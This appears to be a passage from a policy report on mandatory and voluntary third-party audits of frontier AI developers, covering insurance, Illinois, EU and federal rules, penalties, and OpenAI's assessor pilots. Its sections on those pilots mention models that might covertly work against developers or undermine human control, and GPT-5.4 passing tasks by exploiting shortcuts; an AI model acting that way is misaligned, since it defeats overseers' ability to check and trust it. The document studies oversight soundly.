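Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more optimistic than Weil about catastrophes. He thinks insurers with enough at stake would invest heavily in inspections and risk models. He recommends compulsory cover for catastrophes only, and would forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through a captive (an insurer it owns). Ideally, in his view, the few major developers would share a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). Each would then have a financial interest in the others' safety,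 and none could control the insurer alone.

Weil relies instead on competition, because an insurer that charges too little will eventually lose money on claims. That could take a long time, since with a 2% yearly chance of an incident, an insurer that undercharged the example company would have an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim. In the meantime, it could win customers from stricter insurers by accepting shallower audits. A mutual would avoid this competition, but its members might agree on lenient terms for themselves. Under either arrangement, the law could set a minimum assurance level for the audit.

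## Audits required by law

A legislature can require audits of all frontier developers, including those that buyers and insurers can't pressure because they don't want the contracts or coverage on offer. It can also impose the requirement on every developer at once, so that no company loses customers by going first.

In the running example, whose figures are all invented, an audit that delayed a release and helped competitors lowered the company's balance from −$29 million to −$47 million a year. If competitors must undergo the same audit, they lose the same time and the balance returns to −$29 million. Auditors will also find faults at some competitors, which leaves worried customers with fewer alternatives. If that cut the loss from publishing a fault from $200 million to $120 million, the balance would rise to −$13 million. The company would still prefer to avoid the audit, so the law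 needs a penalty that makes refusing worse than complying.

### What the law requires now

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits, through its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. From January 1, 2028, frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company that qualifies later has 90 days to comply. The auditor must have proven expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to state officials, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

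Illinois is the only state that requires audits of frontier AI developers. DLA Piper (2026) describes the Illinois act as the only American AI law with a third-party audit requirement, but a New York City law on hiring software, discussed below, also has one.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also make large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and state how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer could comply by truthfully reporting that none were involved. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement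 before passing the bill.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but doesn't require outsiders to do it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies sign the code voluntarily as a way of showing that they comply with the act. Its safety and security chapter commits them to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, with two exceptions:

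- **A similarly safe model.** The company can skip outside testing if it can show that the new model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the code's risk assessment.
- **No qualified evaluator.** The company can proceed without one if it searched early and found nobody, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

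The second exception could apply often because evaluators are scarce. A company that offers poor terms may also get no response from qualified evaluators. Even a signatory that uses neither exception has agreed only to tests of its models, not to an audit of the whole organization.

| Law, code or bill | Developers covered | Outside assessment required | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Annual audit from 2028 | State officials and the public, with redactions |
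| California SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million a year | None; must disclose any role outsiders played | The public |
| New York RAISE Act | Revenue above $500 million a year | None | Not applicable |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Outside tests of models, with two exceptions | Mainly the EU's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill), large developers | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Annual compliance audit | Officials and the public, with redactions |
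| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | The annual audit, plus an IVO's report at least every six months | The Commerce Department and the developer receive the IVO's report together |

### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, 2026. The bill would create two layers of checks. An auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework, similar to the Illinois audit. A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards were good enough. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would extend the IVO's work to models the developer uses only internally.

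An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. An emergency order would last 45 days at first, or 90 days with a full written finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The same bill would have stopped states from imposing new requirements for frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary named the Illinois, California and New York laws as targets. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, so Congress could cancel them before any take place.

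Earlier attempts to override state AI laws have mostly failed or lacked the force of a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a later attempt, attached to the annual defense bill, also failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But political pressure can stop a bill before it becomes law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)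 reports that in February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a frontier safety bill there was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier draft that paired audits every six months with a three-year freeze on state laws governing how companies develop models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft's safety rules the best federal proposal so far but considers the draft harmful overall because of the freeze.

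Trahan has since moved further toward the states. On November 19 she released a summary of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Any bill that doesn't pass by early January lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but with a Republican in the White House, the scope and timing of any law remain uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

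### Which companies the duty covers

Legislators usually decide whether a company must be audited based on its revenue, its spending or the computing power it uses. Each measure can miss a dangerous developer.

A revenue threshold misses companies that build advanced models without selling much. Safe Superintelligence Inc., which purchasing rules also don't cover, would be exempt from the Illinois audit if its revenue stayed below $500 million. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering such a company because it counts AI spending, but it also requires $50 million in revenue over three years, so a developer that spent billions and sold nothing would not need an audit. Legislators could close this gap by requiring an audit of any company that meets either the spending or the revenue threshold.

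The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the responsible official could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models would fall below the threshold, and the official could not lower it to include them.

### What the auditor checks

The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company follows the safety framework it wrote. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* lists subjects the framework must cover, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risk that an internal model evades oversight, but the company decides how much to promise on each. If a company promises to test every model for 20 business days and stops after 15, it can fail the audit, though it would probably have passed had it promised only "appropriate testing."

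Suppose the example company rewrites its framework so vaguely that the audit catches only a quarter of its serious faults. The expected cost of an adverse finding falls from 40 to 10, and the gain from avoided incidents falls from 6 to 1.5. The balance therefore improves from −29 to −3.5. A company audited against its own promises gains by promising less, unless someone else sets a minimum.

The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. Its IVOs would then judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This test is harder for a company to weaken by rewriting a document, but it is far harder to apply. Two honest auditors could disagree, because one who expects a model to help cure several diseases could accept a much larger risk than one who doesn't.

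### How often, and who reads the report

An annual report can be out of date within months. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO decide how often to report, as long as it did so at least every six months. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a developer on that schedule would have auditors in its offices almost continuously. The auditors would know the company better, but the company would pay more in fees and spend more staff time on audits.

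Under the bill, an IVO would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over the wording before an official saw it. The report would also have to describe any limits on the auditor's access. The annual compliance report would instead go to the developer first. The developer would then publish it with redactions, explain the nature of each redaction, and give the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. But elsewhere the bill refers to sending officials a redacted report. Legislators should clarify which version officials would receive, because an official who sees only the redacted one can't tell whether the company removed trade secrets or embarrassing information.

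Auditors also need employees who will talk to them. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and to update employees each month on the reports they file. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that this goes beyond California's protections. The requirement doesn't specify what staff may share with an auditor, which became a pressing question after OpenAI's October dismissals.

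### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has had a weak audit requirement for several years. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from screening job applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

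In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule a human decision. An employer can conclude that it needs no audit because its recruiters still make the choices, and it doesn't have to explain that conclusion to anyone. A missing report might mean that the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

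The published audits were also suspiciously favorable. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects people from one group by the highest rate for any group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have decided that the law didn't apply to them and published nothing.

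The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department responsible had received only two complaints in two years, and the city's hotline sent three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls about the law to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

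Frontier laws leave less room for this kind of evasion. A company can't easily dispute whether its revenue exceeds $500 million, and Illinois will require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements from January 2027. State officials will therefore know whose audit is missing. Companies still have room for discretion in the promises they put into their frameworks and in the EU code's two exceptions.

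### How large the penalty must be

A company that considers only cost will comply when the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the cost of the audit. The example company's balance is −29, so if the state detects half of all refusals, the fine must exceed 29 ÷ 0.5 = 58. If the state detected only one violation in 17, roughly the New York City department's rate, the fine would have to exceed 493.

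The table compares real penalty ceilings with that requirement, in millions of dollars. It assumes that a refusal lasts a year and that the authority imposes the maximum.

| Law or bill | Ceiling | Most that a year's refusal could cost | Expected cost if detected half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | $1,500 a day for each tool | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 | 1.5 |
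| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if higher | 150, for a company with $5 billion in revenue | 75 |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million a day for each violation | 365 | 182.5 |

The Illinois penalty is far too small to outweigh the example company's reluctance. A missing report is easy to notice, so the chance of detection may be close to one, but even then the fine would have to exceed 29. If the attorney general counted the missing audit, summary and report as three violations, the fines would total at most $9 million. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the company would not also face private lawsuits under it.

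California's and New York's maximum penalties are similarly low, but neither state requires an audit. In Europe, refusing outside testing does not by itself expose a company to the 3% fine, because the code is voluntary and the company can try to show compliance with the AI Act in another way. Only the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would clearly exceed 58, and that would take 58 days at the maximum rate.

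Few large companies would openly defy a state law to save $29 million. Doing so would alarm customers and investors, and would give injured people a useful argument in a negligence case. A small fine is therefore more likely to produce a poor audit than no audit. The example company's balance is +$1.6 million for an audit that finds one serious fault in ten, which is $30.6 million better than its balance for a thorough audit. To make it choose the thorough audit, the law would have to punish shallow audits, which are harder to recognize than missing ones. If officials recognized a shallow audit one time in ten, the fine would have to exceed $306 million. A legislature that can't set a fine that high can define a minimum depth for the audit and give officials the auditor's working papers, so that they recognize shallow audits more often.

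### Volunteering to head off a law

A developer may accept an audit before any law requires one, hoping to dissuade legislators from regulating it. Suppose the example company fears a law that would cost it 100 a year, and a voluntary audit would lower the chance of that law by 30 percentage points. The audit is then worth an extra 30, and the balance rises from −29 to +1. Competitors would gain as much from the law's defeat without being audited, so each company has reason to wait for another to accept an audit first. If a shallow audit would reassure legislators equally well, the company's balance with one would be +31.6.

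Evidence from other industries gives reasons for both hope and worry about voluntary self-regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) found that American companies reduced toxic pollution faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, especially states that started with a lot of pollution. The paper used membership as a sign that stricter law was likely. But *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, a program the chemical industry set up after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. The program did not penalize members that fell short, so weak performers could get the benefits of membership with little effort.

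In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to accept voluntary commitments in place of state rules, by treating developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The embedded evaluators were announced in September 2026, two months after Illinois passed its law. This timing is consistent with the idea that the prospect of compulsory audits encourages voluntary ones. Large developers will need auditors by 2028 anyway, and those that start early can influence what auditors and legislators consider normal. But other pressures in those weeks make it impossible to measure how much the Illinois law contributed.

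A developer that expects Congress to cancel Illinois's audit requirement has less reason to prepare for an audit. A state that postpones the start date of its requirement gives developers more time to wait for Congress to act.

### Where the developers stand

Most developers accept some legal duties, but few have taken a clear public position on compulsory audits.

- **SB 1047 (California, 2024).** This bill would have required annual audits, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.
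- **SB 53 (California, 2025).** Anthropic endorsed it, by which time the audit requirement had gone. OpenAI asked for the substitution described above.
- **The RAISE Act (New York, 2025).** OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when the governor signed it, while calling for a national law.
- **The EU Code of Practice (2025).** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the outside testing. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty.
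- **SB 315 (Illinois, 2026).** Legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of trade secrets after Anthropic and others raised concerns. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.
- **The FRONTIER Act (federal, 2026).** Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said that large developers already support third-party auditing, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That is a politician's account of their views. CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, wants one national standard and was not among the organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

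A developer can sincerely support audits in principle and still benefit greatly from the details of the law that requires them. Confidentiality rules and a later start date reduce the burden on the developer, and a federal law that overrides stricter state laws would reduce it further.

### The case against compulsory audits

Critics of mandates expect companies to produce paperwork instead of safety. An auditor checking a fixed list of requirements may pass a company whose documents are in order but whose model is dangerous. Local Law 144 shows how narrow such a check can be, since an employer satisfies it by publishing a few selection ratios, even if applicants never find them. But the old system of self-assessment for defense suppliers also produced paperwork, and nobody independent checked most of it. The risk of box-ticking does little to justify leaving developers unexamined, but it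 is a good reason to let auditors follow up on what they find, as the FRONTIER Act's adequacy review would.

The shortage of auditors is a stronger objection. Apollo Research committed about a third of its staff to a single four-month engagement with OpenAI, and a law could require that much work for every large developer at once. The suspended CMMC program shows the risk of setting a deadline that arrives before enough assessors are available. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by giving very large developers a year from the date when the government first licenses an IVO with room for a client. But a single IVO with room for one client would start that year for all of them. It would be safer to start the year only when licensed auditors could serve most of the companies covered.

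Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in November that outside testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days, and sometimes 60, to examine a model before release. The agency could use classified knowledge of weapons that no private auditor has, but it would not examine how a company runs itself.

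CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, warns that inconsistent state requirements would burden smaller businesses most, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. For audits, the thresholds largely prevent this. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company that Illinois covers 0.2% of its revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would exempt anyone who had spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years. Conflicting rules are a more serious problem for large developers. If five states each required their own audit, and each audit cost the example company 10 in fees and staff time, it would pay 50 a year for mostly repetitive work. Illinois partially solves this by requiring its officials to list any federal requirements that are at least as strict, which developers can then meet instead of the state's, according to Morrison Foerster's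 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. States could recognize each other's audits in the same way.

A mandate can also discourage companies from doing more than it requires. While audits are voluntary, a developer can distinguish itself by accepting one. Once every large developer has been audited, having had an audit no longer sets a company apart, and a developer considering an AAL-2 audit may settle for the legal minimum. Publishing each audit's assurance level beside the company's name would let developers that exceed the minimum keep some of that advantage.

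## Writing audit terms that a company will sign and outsiders can trust

Whether an audit is voluntary or required by law, the developer and the auditor have to agree on terms, which determine what the auditor can examine and what the public learns. In the running example, whose figures are all invented, complete secrecy would raise the company's balance from −$29 million to +$11 million a year, because an adverse finding would no longer cost it anything. But outsiders would have no reason to trust the audit. A good contract lowers the company's costs while still letting the auditor publish conclusions the company dislikes.

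OpenAI's recent agreements show how hard it is to write such terms. On September 22, 2026, ten days after Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", the company published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle was that the company should have time to fix faults before publication. On November 16, OpenAI announced pilot agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a research company that studies how models work internally.

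### The four pilots compared

The most detailed terms are in two assessors' own announcements, Apollo Research's and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, six people | Six weeks from early December | Not known | Not known |
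| Task | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | Judge OpenAI's own alignment tests | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behavior |
| Access | Selected models, including unreleased and partly trained ones; relevant code, data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests; transcripts; safety documents | Partly trained models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Internal models and systems |
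| Staff contacts | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | People OpenAI approves | Not known | Not known |
| What staff say | Publishable only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo proves it independently | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Not known | Not known |
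| Publication | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Not known | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR expects to test whether OpenAI's monitoring systems detect dangerous behavior, but the two organizations were still discussing the scope of that work in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

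Goodfire's work is useful but hardly counts as an audit, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Without Goodfire, OpenAI has three outside auditors.

### Scope

Companies fear an open-ended search that ties up their engineers for months, but auditors need enough freedom to find problems nobody thought to list. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI addresses this by naming four claims for Apollo to test, including that training did not encourage models to undermine human control and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Each claim gives Apollo something definite to try to disprove. But Apollo can examine only the models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI, so it could miss the same behavior in other models.

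METR has more freedom within a narrower area. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR decides what to look for in it and how. A workable contract could combine the two approaches by listing the claims and reserving, say, a fifth of the auditor's time for questions the auditor chooses.

The audit should also cover models that the company uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

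A company can weaken even a well-chosen test by giving the auditor too little computing power. In a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Performance was still rising at the highest budget. The contract should therefore set a token budget at least as large as a determined attacker would use, and the auditor should publish the figure.

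### Access to systems

The company's main fear here is that an outsider will learn its training methods, but the auditor needs to see the evidence itself, not a selection the company has prepared. METR proposed in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's pilot would be "less expansive" than that, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

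OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The promise is welcome but hard to enforce, since almost anything inside an AI company is arguably intellectual property and outsiders can't see why the company withheld something.

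Transluce has a better safeguard in its pilot with OpenAI. It can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then judge the refusals without guessing OpenAI's reasons. A stronger version would automatically give the auditor anything the company's own risk team used to support the claim under test, and require the company to explain every refusal in writing.

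More access also means more material to read. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, expects the six METR researchers with employee-level access at Anthropic to spend most of their capacity keeping up with documents. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The auditor can partly address this by choosing its own random samples and stating how much it left unread.

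### Access to staff

Employees can tell an auditor which documents are misleading and which tests nobody trusts. Companies worry that a casual or mistaken remark will appear in a public report as fact, or that staff will reveal secrets unrelated to the audit.

OpenAI handles these worries by controlling whom Apollo talks to and how it uses what employees say. Apollo can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. Apollo can publish information from these discussions only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides an "attestation", a formal confirmation. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

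Attestation prevents one employee's error from becoming a public accusation. But it gives the company power over the most damaging testimony. A request for confirmation may also reveal who spoke if only three people knew the fact. Employees will be especially wary of this after OpenAI's October dismissals.

According to UA.News, Anthropic has gone further by encouraging its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. A company unwilling to do that could still let the auditor choose employees from certain departments to interview without a manager present. It could give employees written permission to answer questions within the audit's scope. The auditor could submit statements for confirmation in batches, without names, and treat a lack of response within ten business days as a refusal.

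### Security

Fear of leaks can decide whether a company accepts an audit. The second invented company agreed to one only after better confidentiality terms protected its secret training method. The security rules must still let the auditor do its work and keep its notes private.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), which covers access beyond asking a model questions, recommends combining technical protections with on-site work and confidentiality agreements. The recent pilots take a similar approach. OpenAI will give Transluce's staff devices and a workspace at its offices, and Anthropic has issued laptops to METR's researchers. These arrangements keep sensitive files inside the company, but they could also let the company see which files the auditor opens. The contract should bar the company from using its security logs to follow the auditor's reasoning or identify employees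 who speak to the auditor.

For some tests, neither the company nor the auditor has to reveal its secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the think tank AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model's weights and AVERI's questions entered a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's owner. Both sides had approved the code that would run there, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. This kept Google from learning the questions and training a model to answer them. The method suits fixed sets of questions, but auditors can't use it to interview staff or investigate a release decision.

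### Correcting factual errors

Companies reasonably ask to read a draft of the audit report, because an auditor can misunderstand an unfamiliar system. But a company may use the review to negotiate over the conclusions.

METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows the difference between errors a company may ask an auditor to correct and judgments it should leave to the auditor. At first the model seemed able to complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, reviewers then found that it had passed some of them by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR discounted those. OpenAI could fairly have asked for a correction if METR had miscounted the tasks. But the auditor should judge whether a shortcut counts as success, and should publish both figures.

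A contract could give the company ten business days to submit written corrections with supporting evidence. The auditor would decide which to accept and keep a record of every correction submitted. If the company still disagreed, it could publish a reply alongside the report.

### Time to repair before publication

A repair period helps the example company more than any other term except secrecy. If the auditor waits 90 days before publishing a serious fault, as security researchers often do for software makers, customers learn of the fault and its repair together, and the loss on publication falls from 200 to 80. The expected cost of an adverse finding then falls from 40 to 16, which raises the balance from −29 to −5.

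That figure is for a company that repairs every fault in time. If it repaired only half, and publishing the others still cost 200 each, the average loss would be 140 and the balance −17. The company therefore has good reason to work quickly, as long as it can't extend the deadline and the auditor publishes on the 90th day whether or not the repair is finished.

The delay harms the public. In the example, an open fault has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing an incident that costs outsiders 3,000, so 90 days of exposure costs them an expected 74. Immediate publication would not prevent all of this loss, because describing a weak safeguard can help criminals until the company fixes it. The public loses most when people could have protected themselves if they had known about the fault. For example, a hospital might have stopped using the system, or a buyer might have postponed a contract.

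Some faults should therefore not wait for the end of the repair period, at least for the people who can act on them.

| Fault | Who should hear of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A model or attacker is already harming another organization | That organization and the authorities | Immediately |
| A catastrophe looks imminent | The authorities | Within 72 hours, as the FRONTIER Act would require of an IVO |
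| Users can avoid the danger by changing how they use the system | Users, without technical details | Within days |
| A published safety claim is false and customers rely on it | The public | As soon as the auditor confirms it |
| The company is about to release the faulty model | The board and the authorities | Before release |

Audit terms should not give a company a repair period for a false claim, because it can correct a statement in an afternoon. If the correction would reveal an exploitable weakness, the company can withdraw the claim first and explain why later.

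### Redaction and the right to describe it

Auditors learn things that nobody should publish, such as customers' data or instructions for defeating a safeguard. The company wants these removed from the published report, but the auditor needs to be sure that the company can't also remove embarrassing findings.

The wording of the redaction clause greatly affects how much a company can ask an auditor to remove. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrowly defined categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an auditor sees inside a company is non-public, so this wording barely limits what OpenAI can request.

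Even with narrow categories, a redaction can remove important evidence. In November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this acceleration, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR told readers that the report was missing some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, so they have to trust METR for that part of its reasoning. They can check the reasoning in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which states at the start that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

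Apollo negotiated a similar right with OpenAI, which it calls "meta-transparency". Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, including questions it couldn't assess and the effect of any redactions. Suppose Apollo concludes that a model has not tried to undermine OpenAI's controls, but OpenAI removes most of the evidence. Apollo can tell readers how much they are taking on trust, rather than having to publish a conclusion that looks better supported than it is or publish nothing. OpenAI also has some reason to redact less, because readers will know that it redacted something.

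Readers who learn that evidence is missing still can't tell whether it was reassuring or alarming. To address this, a second auditor or a public official could read the full report and state publicly whether the redacted version gives a fair impression.

### Disputes and publication

Disagreements over access or redaction have to be settled before the audit ends. A three-week dispute would take up half of Transluce's pilot. Transluce can take a dispute from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. Transluce can therefore bypass managers who want to hide a problem, but the committee is still part of the organization being audited. A contract could limit each stage to five business days and send anything still unresolved to an arbitrator both sides chose at the start.

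The most important term is the right to publish without permission. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. The November pilots are better because Transluce has editorial control of its report and Apollo can publish its own conclusions. Anthropic offers three levels of access. Assessors at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Only METR is at the highest level, and Anthropic has given up any right to block METR's reports.

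OpenAI's agreement with Transluce still contains one serious restriction. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results about it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so it would learn of a fault in that model, but the public might not. If the restriction is meant to keep an unreleased model secret, the contract could let Transluce publish when OpenAI releases the model or after six months, whichever comes first.

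### Employee-like access, promised and delivered

Many AI safety researchers think these pilots fall well short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the staff's messaging service. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor. Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

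OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

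The reply explains why OpenAI might start cautiously, but not why it promised more. The lack of a standard didn't stop Anthropic from announcing much broader terms a month earlier. The pilots are still an improvement on approval by the communications team. Apollo will collect direct evidence of the kind an AAL-2 audit requires, although it will examine one type of risk rather than the whole company.

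### Terms that change the company's incentives

With a repair period, the example company's balance is −5, so it still refuses. Four more terms could change its decision. The table adds each one to the repair period separately, then all four together.

| Added term | Assumed effect | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −5 |
| Commitment to publish before results are known | Extra sales rise from 20 to 26 | +1 |
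| Full report to the board, summary to the public | Expected cost of leaks falls from 5 to 2 | −2 |
| Graded results | Average loss on publication falls from 80 to 60 | −1 |
| Credit for faults the company reports itself | The company reports half of its faults first, at a loss of 20 each | +1 |
| All four | | +12 |

A company that can wait for an audit's results before deciding whether to publish will release only the good ones. To prevent this, it can announce the auditor, the scope and the publication date before work starts. Customers will then notice if a report doesn't appear, and they will trust a clean one more because they know the company couldn't have quietly suppressed a bad one.

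Sending the full report to the board and a summary to the public keeps technical secrets among fewer people. It also makes serious faults harder for directors to ignore, because they can't claim they didn't know about them after receiving a written warning. The summary should still name every serious fault. If the company writes it, the auditor should publicly confirm that it is fair.

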